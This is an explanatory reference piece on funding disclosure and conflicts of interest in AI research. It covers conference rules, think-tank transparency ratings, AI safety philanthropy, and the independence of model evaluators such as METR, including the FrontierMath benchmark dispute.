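AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, so conference rules matter more here than the medical journals' form. NeurIPS (2026) has the most detailed rule of the three main machine-learning conferences. The final version of an accepted paper must include two statements, each covering the 36 months before submission. In the first, authors list outside support for the work, including donated hardware, cloud computing and help with data. In the second, they list financial relationships of any amount with any organization broadly relevant to the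 paper, such as part-time jobs, sabbaticals at companies and payment for advising a start-up.

The NeurIPS disclosure rule clearly covers computing credits and second jobs, which authors might not think of as funding. It is less clear about equity, because neither the text nor the examples mention shares or options. "Financial relationships" could include them, but NeurIPS tells authors to list revenue "paid or promised to be paid," and a founder's shares may pay nothing for years. A professor who owns 5% of a start-up and takes no salary could in good faith read the rule either way. NeurIPS also doesn't ask authors to state amounts.

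Reviewers don't see NeurIPS funding statements, because authors add them only after acceptance. *Funding Transparency Statement*, the NeurIPS page that sets out the rule, describes no checks and no penalty for omissions. Anyone can, however, compare a funding statement with the public profile each author must keep on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions. Authors must list all their affiliations there, including one-day-a-week consulting, and NeurIPS may reject a paper if an author's profile is out of date. NeurIPS collects this information to keep people from reviewing their colleagues' papers.

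The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires authors to disclose financial conflicts when they submit a paper, according to its *Peer-review Ethics*. The policy's example is industry funding for work that evaluates or promotes the funder's product. Only the program chairs and the integrity chair see the disclosure at first, though the program chairs can share limited details with reviewers. If ICML accepts the paper, the final version must include a brief statement of relevant conflicts and financial support. Disclosure at submission lets the chairs consider a conflict before they accept a paper, whereas NeurIPS's statement comes too late for that. But ICML doesn't specify how far back authors must look, and it leaves them to decide what is relevant.

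The third conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), has a code of ethics that all authors must acknowledge. The code tells researchers to consider competing interests, including funding, and to "report any possible conflicts" (ICLR). The natural place to report them is a paper's ethics statement, but this is optional under the author guidelines for the 2027 conference, although a statement on the use of AI tools is compulsory (ICLR). A paper can therefore omit a grant from an AI company without breaking any formatting rule.

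Many AI papers appear first on arXiv, a preprint server where authors post their own papers, often before peer review. In its *Submission Guidelines*, arXiv does not ask for a statement of funding or competing interests, though authors can include one. A paper that later complies with the NeurIPS rule may therefore circulate for months without a funding statement, and journalists and policymakers may read only that version.

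Preprint servers could ask for more information about authors' financial ties, as those in biology and medicine do. medRxiv, a server for health research, tells authors to say whether they or their institutions received relevant payments or services in the past 36 months. Its sister server for biology added separate fields for funders' names and grant numbers in September 2025 (bioRxiv (2025)), and medRxiv did the same in May 2026 (medRxiv (2026)). Authors can choose funders from a standard list, which makes it easier to find all the papers that one organization funded. Funders wanted the change because they struggled to track the research they support, but their critics could use the data too.

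### What universities must report

The US rule on conflicts of interest in federally funded health research covers few computer scientists. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic computer science, also requires universities to collect disclosures of researchers' financial interests and manage any conflicts. Unlike the health rule, its policy does not require universities to give the public information about these conflicts, so readers of a professor's papers may not know about shares in an AI company that the professor has disclosed to the university.

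Universities have a separate duty to report foreign money under Section 117 of the Higher Education Act. They must report gifts from and contracts with a foreign source worth $250,000 or more in a calendar year, alone or combined (U.S. Code's *Disclosures of foreign gifts*). The threshold applies to each source separately, so two $200,000 gifts from unrelated foreign companies would not count. A university must also report if a foreign source owns or controls it. The law covers accredited institutions that receive federal aid and offer at least a bachelor's degree or a two-year transfer program (Congressional Research Service's *Section 117 of the Higher Education Act*). Reports are due by January 31 or July 31, whichever comes first (Federal Student Aid's *Frequently asked questions*).

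Universities and the government disagree about whether the public should learn who universities' foreign donors are. In *The Legal Battle to Reveal Universities' Foreign Funders*, Quinn (2026) explains that the law requires universities to report only the country of a non-governmental foreign source. The first Trump administration began demanding names and addresses about six years ago. The American Council on Education, a university association, warned that publishing them could expose donors to religious and other persecution, and the Education Department promised to keep the names and addresses confidential.

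In summer 2026 the department published the names of 92 foreign entities and their gifts to particular universities. It planned to release names from earlier years on October 2, but the Association of American Universities sued and won a temporary order. In November federal judge Tanya Chutkan issued a preliminary injunction. She wrote that Section 117 does not require the association's members to identify these donors, and found "little to no coherence" in the decision to publish. The case continues. The administration says it is worried about stolen research and foreign propaganda, and pro-Israel groups have filed briefs supporting release because of concerns about money from Qatar and China.

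Even if the department wins, its database will show little about who funds AI research. It would include a $300,000 gift from a Chinese technology company to a computer science department, but not a $30 million gift from an American one. It also covers only money that goes to the university, so a foreign company's consulting fee to a professor would not appear.

### The comparison with tobacco

The best-known critique of technology companies' ties to AI academics is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla. The title plays on Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry effort to recruit scientists who would cast doubt on the dangers of secondhand smoke. The Abdallas argued that technology companies, like tobacco companies before them, fund academics to look socially responsible, influence universities' decisions, steer scientists' questions and find sympathetic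 experts. To criticize the 2019 NeurIPS AI conference, they asked readers to imagine a health policy conference that year where tobacco companies had paid for much of the event and for many of the speakers.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) discusses the funding and job histories of computer science professors at four leading universities, including MIT and Stanford. A large majority of those whose histories could be traced had at some point received money from a big technology company or worked for one. This test is very broad, since it includes an internship 15 years earlier. Four elite departments may also have closer ties to industry than most.

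There are good objections to the analogy. Tobacco companies hid evidence that their product killed people, while much technology funding pays for ordinary engineering research with no bearing on a company's harms. Working in industry is also a normal part of a computer scientist's career, as it is for a chemist. But the comparison is about methods of influence, and it doesn't require AI to be as harmful as cigarettes. Sound research can also serve an industry's interests, as Hueper's work on asbestos did for tobacco companies, so the quality of the research that technology companies fund doesn't rule out influence.

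Since 2020, researchers have measured industry's presence at AI conferences more widely, including by counting the funders that papers acknowledge. Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023. Such counts cannot show how many industry ties academics do not disclose.

### A check on undisclosed ties in social media research

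In the neighboring field of social media research, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They checked whether each of the 1,210 authors had received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of these companies, or collaborated with their employees. They used OpenAlex, a public database of research papers, and the companies' award announcements, and checked every funding and employment tie by hand against other sources.

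An article had a "disclosable tie" if at least one author had a link to one of the companies within the journal's disclosure period, which was three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. The link counted even if the article was about a different company's platform. By this standard 49% of the articles had a tie, but readers could identify one in only 20%, including from author affiliations and acknowledgments. Only 13% of articles declared a competing interest. Of the 227 that explicitly declared none, 42% had a disclosable tie.

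Past collaboration was the most common kind of tie, followed by funding, and employment was relatively rare, so these figures don't mean that half the articles had company funding. Many researchers would not consider a paper they wrote with a Microsoft scientist three years earlier to be a competing interest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reply that articles with visible ties had a similar mix of collaboration, funding and employment, so the type of tie does not seem to explain who disclosed. This only partly answers the objection, because someone with both a grant and a past collaboration may have thought only the grant worth mentioning.

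The study also checked the people who decide what gets published.

| Group checked | Number | With a disclosable tie |
|---|---|---|
| Articles, through their authors | 295 | 49% |
| Individual authors | 1,210 | 21% |
| Academic editors | 80 | 34% |
| Reviewers who agreed to be named | 82 | 30% |

Half the articles had an industry tie, although only a fifth of the authors did, because an article counts if any one of its authors has a tie and some authors publish often. Authors with six or more articles in the sample almost always had ties. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration.

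Editors with recent industry ties handled about a third of the articles that had an academic editor, and none of those ties were disclosed in the published articles. The editors and reviewers may have told the journals about their ties privately. Of the articles handled by editors with industry ties, 11% were by the editors' current or recent co-authors. The study found no such cases among the other editors.

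Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the articles had an industry tie through an author, editor or reviewer, and conclude that at most one in five was independent of industry influence. That conclusion goes too far because the estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the few who agreed to be named, and because a tie is only an opportunity for influence.

The articles' topics offer some evidence of industry influence. The study sorted the articles into five groups by the sources they cited. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, much of which tests how users respond to false headlines, and unusually rare in research on how platforms work, which is more likely to find fault with a company's product. The other three groups, including mental health, were close to the average. This pattern fits the worry that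 companies direct attention toward users' mistakes, but the study doesn't establish whether money changed researchers' interests or went to researchers who already had those interests.

Articles with industry ties also received about twice as much attention as the others, counting citations, news coverage and mentions in policy documents. Either publicity or access to companies' data could explain the difference.

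The study probably misses many ties. The researchers could also consult editors' CVs, which often list grants that never appear in a paper. Published funding statements and companies' lists of awards showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor (95% credible interval 5% to 25%). Many of the missing ties may belong to people already counted as having one, so finding them would not raise the 49% figure in proportion. The search also could not reliably detect gifts, shares or consulting. A similar study of AI papers could use OpenReview profiles to find second jobs, but not shares or gifts.

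Outsiders can't easily check the classifications, because the researchers withheld their data and code to avoid identifying individuals. They did disclose their own ties in unusual detail, down to conference accommodation paid for by Google and Meta. Two of them belong to a University of Washington center that has received funding and cloud credits from Microsoft, one of the four companies in the study.

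### When everyone in the field already knows

A dispute over an AI policy article raises the question of whether authors need to disclose ties that are already public. In 2024, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before committing heavily to a policy. Casper and colleagues, who think this standard could delay needed rules, counted five authors with company affiliations that the article did not disclose. The five were Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research; Fei-Fei Li, a cofounder of the start-up World Labs; and three cofounders of companies including Databricks and Together AI.

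According to a note added to the article in October 2024, several authors had "unlisted affiliations" besides their universities, and the views were personal. The note did not name the companies, so Casper and colleagues still consider the conflicts undisclosed and call the industry ties "conveniently hidden."

Anyone could have found Pineau's job at Meta with a quick search, and most AI researchers already knew about it, so "hidden" is too strong. The article also supported reporting of AI incidents and asked policymakers to look into transparency requirements, which means it was not simply a case against regulation. But it was written for policymakers, and the ties were undisclosed to a legislator's aide who saw a list of professors and had no reason to search for their companies. The later note indicated only that there were ties to look up, though one more sentence could have named the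 companies.

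## Donor disclosure by think tanks and AI nonprofits

Think tanks write for legislators and their aides. *Who funds think tanks and why* (The Good Lobby, 2025) notes that US law does not require think tanks to name their donors. Most are charities, so the public copies of their tax returns can leave out contributors' names. Readers therefore depend heavily on what a think tank puts on its website. AI nonprofits are equally free to choose what they publish.

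### Two ways of rating think tanks

Transparify, a group based in Tbilisi, Georgia, rated think tanks from zero to five stars on what their websites disclosed about their funders. Its report *How Transparent are Think Tanks about Who Funds Them?* (2014) covers 169 think tanks in 47 countries.

| Stars | What the website shows | Think tanks in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Five | All donors, with the amounts and sources for particular projects | 21 |
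| Four | All donors above $5,000, in at least four precise funding brackets, with no more than 15% anonymous | 14 |
| Three | All or most donors, in two or three broad brackets | 13 |
| Two | All or many donors, with little or no financial information | 70 |
| One | Some donors, not listed systematically | 30 |
| Zero | Nothing relevant, or nothing less than three years old | 21 |

At least two people rated each website independently, and an adjudicator settled disagreements. The most common rating was two stars, which usually meant that a think tank named its donors but not the amounts they gave. The medical journals' form also leaves out amounts. Only two of the 35 US think tanks got five stars. The Center for a New American Security, whose head is now one of Anthropic's trustees, got two stars.

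Transparify gave its own funder, the Open Society Foundations, zero stars because the foundation's website named George Soros as founder but did not say where its money came from. The rating suggests that the raters did not favor their sponsor, though it also shows how literally they applied the criteria. The stars measure openness, not independence, so a think tank that relies entirely on one company can get five stars if it discloses that funding in enough detail.

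The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for a less interventionist US foreign policy, launched its Think Tank Funding Tracker in January 2025. The tracker scores each think tank out of five using five yes-or-no questions. In *A Conversation with the Quincy Institute's Nick Cleveland-Stout* (Hartmann, 2025), one of its developers said the team wanted the scale to be as objective as possible. Yes-or-no questions leave less room for disagreement among raters than Transparify's "broad" and "precise" brackets, but two think tanks with the same score may be withholding different information.

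In the tracker, nine of the top 50 US foreign policy think tanks were fully transparent, 23 were partially transparent and 18 named no donors (TRT World, 2025). The partially transparent ones kept some donors anonymous, left out amounts or published their lists irregularly, according to a study co-author in On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025). The 50 received at least $110 million from foreign governments and $35 million from defense contractors over five years.

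A 2026 update extended the tracker to 75 think tanks, about 40% of which disclosed no donors. Because the sample is larger, this is not necessarily a decline from 2025. The tracker adds up money from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors, so a gift from an AI company would appear only if the company were also one of those contractors.

Quincy is an advocate as well as a rater. Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*, which announced the update, suggests that funding "might explain" why so many think tanks backed the US attack on Iran in February 2026. It doesn't compare the positions of think tanks that took such money with those that didn't. Several of the groups it criticizes name no donors, so any link between their funding and their views is a guess. Quincy's counts of which think tanks disclose their donors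 are more reliable, because anyone can check them against the think tanks' websites.

### Whether ratings changed behavior

Transparify emailed 154 think tanks that had fallen short of five stars and invited them to check their ratings. Within months, 15 had put more information online, 10 of them enough to reach four or five stars. The number of think tanks with at least four stars rose from 25 in January 2014 to 35 in April.

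The timing suggests that the emails helped, but Transparify was measuring its own effect and had no comparison group of think tanks it had left alone. More than 20 of the think tanks it spoke to said they had already been thinking about becoming more transparent, so the rating may only have led them to do so sooner.

Later totals are harder to interpret. Transparify's *Featured Five-Star Transparency* counts 95 think tanks with four or five stars by 2018, but Transparify had also enlarged its sample, which had reached 200 by 2016 according to Chatham House's *Financial transparency ranking*. Some think tanks also volunteered. The Elcano Royal Institute, which Transparify had never rated, got in touch to point out how much it disclosed. Open institutions have the most reason to volunteer, so the total can rise without any secretive think tank changing its practice.

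More recent evidence from the United States is discouraging. Foreign government funding rose 36% between 2019 and 2023 with "no apparent increase in transparency," according to an opinion article in The Hill about Quincy's tracker. Transparify ranked North America first for transparency in 2014, but in On Think Tanks' 2025 survey only 35% of North American respondents said they disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67% in Asia and 58% in Africa.

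The two rankings aren't comparable, because Transparify inspected the websites of prominent institutions and the survey relied on whoever answered. Still, neither Quincy's results nor the survey's match Transparify's 2014 prediction that four or five stars might become the norm within a few years. In 2014, Transparify gave the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, two stars for listing many or all of its donors. Quincy now says the institute reveals nothing about them. Either the institute now discloses less or the two raters read its website differently.

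Ratings probably work best on institutions that are willing to disclose their funders and need a reminder. As a stronger incentive, Transparify proposed that journalists add "does not disclose its funders" whenever they quote a secretive think tank. That would penalize the think tank each time it sought publicity, whereas a low star rating is easy to ignore.

### What AI nonprofits publish

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress, has one of the more detailed funding pages. *Our Funding* lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with the date and exact amount. An earlier version had a threshold of $100,000. Three entries are gifts from donor-advised funds, and Epoch names the person behind each, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. An unredacted tax return would have named only the charity that held Tallinn's account.

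Epoch also lists its paying clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. This is useful because the IRS donor schedule leaves out fees for services. But Epoch does not say how much each client paid, and it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI, which commissioned Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, accounts for 1% of Epoch's income or 20%. Epoch also says that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, but it doesn't name the companies.

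FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical research on AI safety, caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its annual total, according to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*. It promises to publish the fraction of its revenue that comes from consulting for these developers, and to say in its papers when paid work informed the research. It accepts confidentiality agreements, so it often can't discuss its tests of unreleased models, but it says it will never sign away its freedom to comment on models that are already public.

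Unlike disclosure, a 10% cap on revenue from developers limits how much FAR.AI would lose if a client left. But in a year with $30 million in revenue, developers could still pay up to $3 million, which might be most of one team's budget. The cap also covers "charitable entities acting on behalf of for-profit developers," a phrase the policy doesn't define. The AI Safety Fund, backed by an association of large AI companies called the Frontier Model Forum, was one of FAR.AI's main supporters in 2025. Whether the fund's grants count toward the cap depends on how FAR.AI interprets the policy.

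The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the AI industry, accepts no corporate money, a policy it has followed as an independent organization since mid-2022. Its website lists the foundations that support it but not the amounts they give. The institute says these grants are generally not tied to particular projects. A ban on corporate donors is simple to state and to check against a list of names, but it doesn't necessarily exclude technology fortunes, since a foundation whose endowment came from technology shares is not a corporate donor.

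Groups closer to industry also vary in what they publish. Chamber of Progress, a trade group for technology companies, has named its corporate partners, including Amazon and Google, but has not disclosed how much each one pays. The Center for a New American Security, which studies AI mainly as a national security issue, publishes enough for the Quincy Institute to calculate that it received $1.42 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024. No comparable figure is available for the American Enterprise Institute, which publishes papers on AI regulation.

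### Three AI groups on Transparify's scale

The stars below are this reference's own reading of the 2014 criteria, not ratings by Transparify.

| Group | What it publishes about donors | Stars | Policy on industry money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Names and nearly all amounts, from $70,000 up | Three | Works for AI companies; owns AI stocks |
| FAR.AI | Names of main supporters and a combined total | Two | No more than 10% of revenue from developers |
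| AI Now | Names of its foundation supporters, no amounts | Two | Accepts no corporate donations |

Epoch is the hardest to rate. Its exact amounts are more informative than the brackets that four stars require, but its disclosure threshold is 14 times Transparify's $5,000, and it gives no amount for a grant from Schmidt Sciences. In a similar case in 2014, Transparify gave three stars to an institution that gave good information about five donors who supplied 69% of its funding but disclosed little about the rest. Epoch's list probably covers a larger share of its donations, so four stars would be defensible.

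The announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters but not the amount each gave. If other donors supplied a large part of the money, one star would be a fairer rating than two.

Epoch ranks above AI Now even though it has much closer financial ties to the companies it studies. Someone deciding which group to trust on AI companies would need both the third and fourth columns of the table.

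### Coefficient Giving and the concentration of safety money

Epoch's list also shows how much the organization depends on a single funder. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations for which Epoch states an amount, or about 96%. Coefficient Giving is also one of FAR.AI's main supporters.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Much of that money has gone to causes other than AI, such as global health and farm animal welfare. In 2026 Coefficient was on track to give about $2 billion across all causes, up from just over $1 billion in 2025.

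AI accounts for a growing part of that. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

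Coefficient now makes grant decisions faster. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million toward a new institute 12 days after a first conversation. Coefficient's staff also encourage grantees to propose bigger plans and help start organizations they think should exist. This gives them more influence over what safety researchers study than they would have if they only responded to applications.

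Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that research groups such as Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support," and that philanthropy can pay for this work before governments are ready to regulate. Coefficient did support AI safety years before most other donors showed interest, which partly explains its dominance. But neither point makes a grantee any freer to disagree with its main funder.

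Some donors to AI safety research also have money invested in AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily exposed to the industry. Coefficient Giving has its own AI investments and has promised future equity from them to a malaria charity (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). Coefficient's grantees therefore have an indirect financial interest in AI companies.

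That interest would tend to favor AI companies, whereas Coefficient's critics in the industry usually accuse it of paying people to exaggerate AI's dangers. Both pressures could exist, and a list of grants can't show which is stronger. A simpler problem is that safety groups could lose funding if AI shares crashed, even if their work were excellent. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations.

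### What Coefficient's database leaves out

Coefficient publishes far more about its giving than many wealthy donors do. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, don't have websites for their philanthropies, according to Kavate (2024), in *Legacy Foundations Love Listing Out Their Grants. Billionaire Givers?*. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each of its funds has a public database with the "vast majority" of its grants. Researchers can use these databases to find funding that grantees have not disclosed, much as medical researchers use Open Payments. For example, a reader can look there for Coefficient's share of FAR.AI's $30 million.

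The databases have several gaps. Coefficient omits a grant from its database in rare cases where publication could endanger the grantee, violate its privacy or make its work much less effective, particularly in sensitive political settings. The exception is reasonable for a group working under a repressive government. It is more debatable for a group that lobbies in Washington, where the reason might be that opponents would use the grant against it. Outsiders can't see the omitted grants, so they can't tell how Coefficient applies the exception.

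Entries typically appear within a few months, but Coefficient sometimes waits for the grantee to announce the grant. It also combines some similar grants into one entry. Until mid-2025, it wrote a short summary of most grants. Without a summary, a reader may see that a policy institute received $3 million for general support but not why Coefficient chose it.

Coefficient and its grantees can also give different figures for the same support. Coefficient says its staff recommended a $68 million renewal for Epoch over three years, while Epoch lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. That is almost exactly a third, so Epoch may be listing only the first year. Neither figure is wrong, but adding up the amounts on Epoch's page would underestimate how much it expects from Coefficient.

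Coefficient's publishing policy covers the grants it makes but not the money it receives. This gap mattered less when one couple provided nearly all of its money. Smith calls Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for new AI wealth. Berger denies that it is the "Anthropic Foundation." If an Anthropic executive gave Coefficient $50 million for AI safety, and Coefficient then funded a group that evaluates Anthropic's models, the database would list Coefficient as the funder. Only a look-through rule would connect the grant to the executive.

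### Rival estimates of the safety money

Coefficient's share of all AI safety funding is difficult to establish, partly because published estimates count different things. The tech-culture scholar Nirit Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict AI regulation or a halt to advanced AI. In 2025 Weiss-Blatt estimated more than $1 billion in funding from a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin and the convicted crypto executive Sam Bankman-Fried (Fortune (2025)). Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map combines past giving with projected sums, so its totals do not show how much money has been spent.

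A much larger estimate by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group hostile to these donors, has the same problem. *The $43 Billion Machine* adds $5.9 billion that donors have already spent to $37.8 billion that they have publicly promised. More than 85% of the total is therefore money they had not yet given. The estimate also covers left-of-center causes and political spending, and it counts Anthropic's founders, investors and employees as part of the network, so it can't be a measure of spending on AI safety research.

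Coefficient's own figures are a better starting point. They total $519 million for 2024 and 2025, but they describe technical safety, security and field building and may exclude some of its policy grants. Calculating Coefficient's share of funding would require the total for the same years and kinds of work. AI companies don't publish what they spend on safety research, so an estimate could at best cover philanthropic funding. Opponents of AI regulation use these funding maps in their campaigns, which is another reason to check what a total includes before repeating it.

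### Withdrawn transparency pledges

Organizations can also go back on a voluntary promise to disclose. OpenAI used to say that the public could see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules, but it refused when WIRED asked for them, according to DailyAI. The refusal became public in early 2024, only months after Sam Altman's firing and return, when outsiders had good reason to read the conflict-of-interest rules.

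WIRED also reported that two nonprofits backed by OpenAI had stopped sharing financial documents they had promised to make available. DailyAI notes that few organizations make such documents public, so these groups were withdrawing an unusual offer. They still had to file tax returns, but these don't usually include the full text of a conflict-of-interest policy.

The OpenAI Foundation now faces similar questions about its grants. Nonprofit leaders interviewed for the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* wondered whether it would become as open as they expect foundations to be. Critics compared it with Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which also controls a large company but has a fully independent board and a long history of disclosure.

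### Paying for AI journalism

Donors with views on AI also pay for news coverage of it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, has pledged to spend $10 million by the end of 2027 on coverage by mainstream and independent outlets, according to Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. It plans to make grants to newsrooms. AI Now, a critic of the industry, also supports journalism and has a journalist in residence. In 2023, OpenAI gave $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which funds local news.

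Funded journalism can hide a donor behind two organizations. Suppose a foundation funds a journalism center, which pays half of a newspaper reporter's salary. The newspaper may credit the center, but readers would have to look up who funds the center and then whether that donor owns AI shares, which they are unlikely to do for a five-minute article.

News organizations usually respond that their editors choose the stories and funders have no say. Editorial control protects individual articles, but a funder can still change the overall coverage by paying for more reporters on one subject, just as a company can change a field by funding researchers whose methods suit it. A newspaper with three grant-funded reporters covering catastrophic risks from AI and none covering its effects on wages will publish more about catastrophe, even if all the reporters are honest. A note under each article could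 name the center and its largest donors.

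## The independence of groups that test AI models

Outside evaluators can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, so they depend on AI companies in a way that think tanks and journalists do not. Even an evaluator that refuses developers' money can lose its access. Its independence therefore depends on who pays it, who owns shares in the companies it tests, who controls its access, who can keep its findings from the public, and whom its staff know or may later work for.

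Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should own no equity in the company they test and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that includes METR, set out further conditions in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, the evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings, and it should have full editorial control. The letter calls on evaluators to disclose and reduce potential conflicts of interest, but none of its specific minimums concerns their donors.

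### The legal test for auditors

Accountants who audit listed companies must meet a much more detailed test of independence. Under SEC rules, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. The rules also ban some ties whether or not they bias the auditor. For example, an accountant working on the audit may not own even one share in the client.

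| Part of independence | Auditors of US listed companies | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The client pays, but independent directors choose the auditor, and the fee can't depend on the result | Takes no money from AI companies but uses their models for free |
| Shares | Accountants on the audit and their spouses can own none of the client's | Aims to reduce conflicts and disclose those that remain |
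| Access | A client that withholds evidence may not get a clean opinion | The AI company decides |
| Publication | The client can't edit the auditor's opinion | The company can redact some information, but METR can disclose that it did |
| Personal ties | Close relatives in senior finance jobs at the client disqualify an auditor | Aims to reduce conflicts and disclose those that remain |

METR's rule on payment is stricter than the one for auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit. But METR writes its own rules and decides whether it has met them, while the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the rules for auditors. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges that two of its partners had become too close to executives at companies they audited, in one case through a romantic relationship.

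Auditors also have more leverage than METR. A listed company must publish audited accounts, but no AI company needs METR's approval to release a model.

### FrontierMath

A dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark (a standard set of test problems), involved a sponsor that both paid for the test and had access to it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the 300 advanced problems that form the benchmark's core, after Epoch had approached several possible funders. OpenAI owned these problems and had access to nearly all the questions and solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

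More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems and signed agreements to keep them secret. Most believed only Epoch would use them, according to a critical post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Many did not know an AI company was paying for the work.

Epoch's contract also required it to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's role. Epoch asked before launching the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI gave permission only ahead of announcing its o3 model on December 20. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark." Readers could not tell from this that OpenAI owned the problems and had seen the solutions.

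Those details came out in January 2025, after complaints online. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologized and said the group should have pushed harder for the right to be open, particularly with the mathematicians. Epoch's later statement shows it had more freedom than the first apologies suggested. It could not name OpenAI, but it could have told every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor, so OpenAI's contract does not excuse Epoch for telling only some of them.

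Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information. It also began setting aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

Earlier disclosure would have let the mathematicians decide whether to write problems for OpenAI. Readers in December would also have known that the company announcing a record score had paid for the test and held most of the answers.

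Disclosure would not have made the test fair, because OpenAI could study the problems and its rivals could not. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on them, but the promise was only verbal, and outsiders could not check it. A company could keep such a promise and still gain an advantage by trying many versions of a model on the problems and releasing the best one. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems or used them to choose which version to release.

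The 50 held-out problems could expose gross cheating but not a modest advantage, because a model that can solve 25% of such problems will usually score between 14% and 38% on a set of 50. OpenAI would also receive the questions and could pay its own mathematicians to solve them.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch could not vouch for it without an independent test. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it solved only about 10% of the problems. The released model was a different version and probably used less computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that the December figure was false. But anyone who relied on the announcement would have expected too much of the product.

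### METR's rules on money and personal ties

METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its income comes mainly from donations, with a small part from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It names many of its supporters, including the Audacious Project (a funding program housed at the conference organizer TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute, but does not disclose how much they gave.

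METR has tightened its rule on gifts from AI company staff. In 2025 it would accept donations from employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. By December 2026, according to METR's *Why donate?*, it could not accept any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company (one that develops the most advanced models). The published wording does not mention former employees, who may still own a lot of company stock.

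The largest exception to METR's ban on company support is free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for the use of their models. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that a group cannot call itself independent if it refuses cash but accepts tokens worth millions of dollars. Free tokens for testing a company's model are hard to object to, since an auditor doesn't pay to see a client's accounts either. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, where they save it money much as a donation would. METR describes the free tokens as "significant," and readers could judge this better if it published their market value.

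Personal ties are harder to limit. METR disclosed in one report that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges, who quotes the disclosure, thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the auditors' standard. The Ernst & Young case suggests this is right for the closest relationships, but no SEC rule bars every friendship between an auditor and a client. METR also needs people who can follow the companies' technical arguments, and many such people could work for those companies instead.

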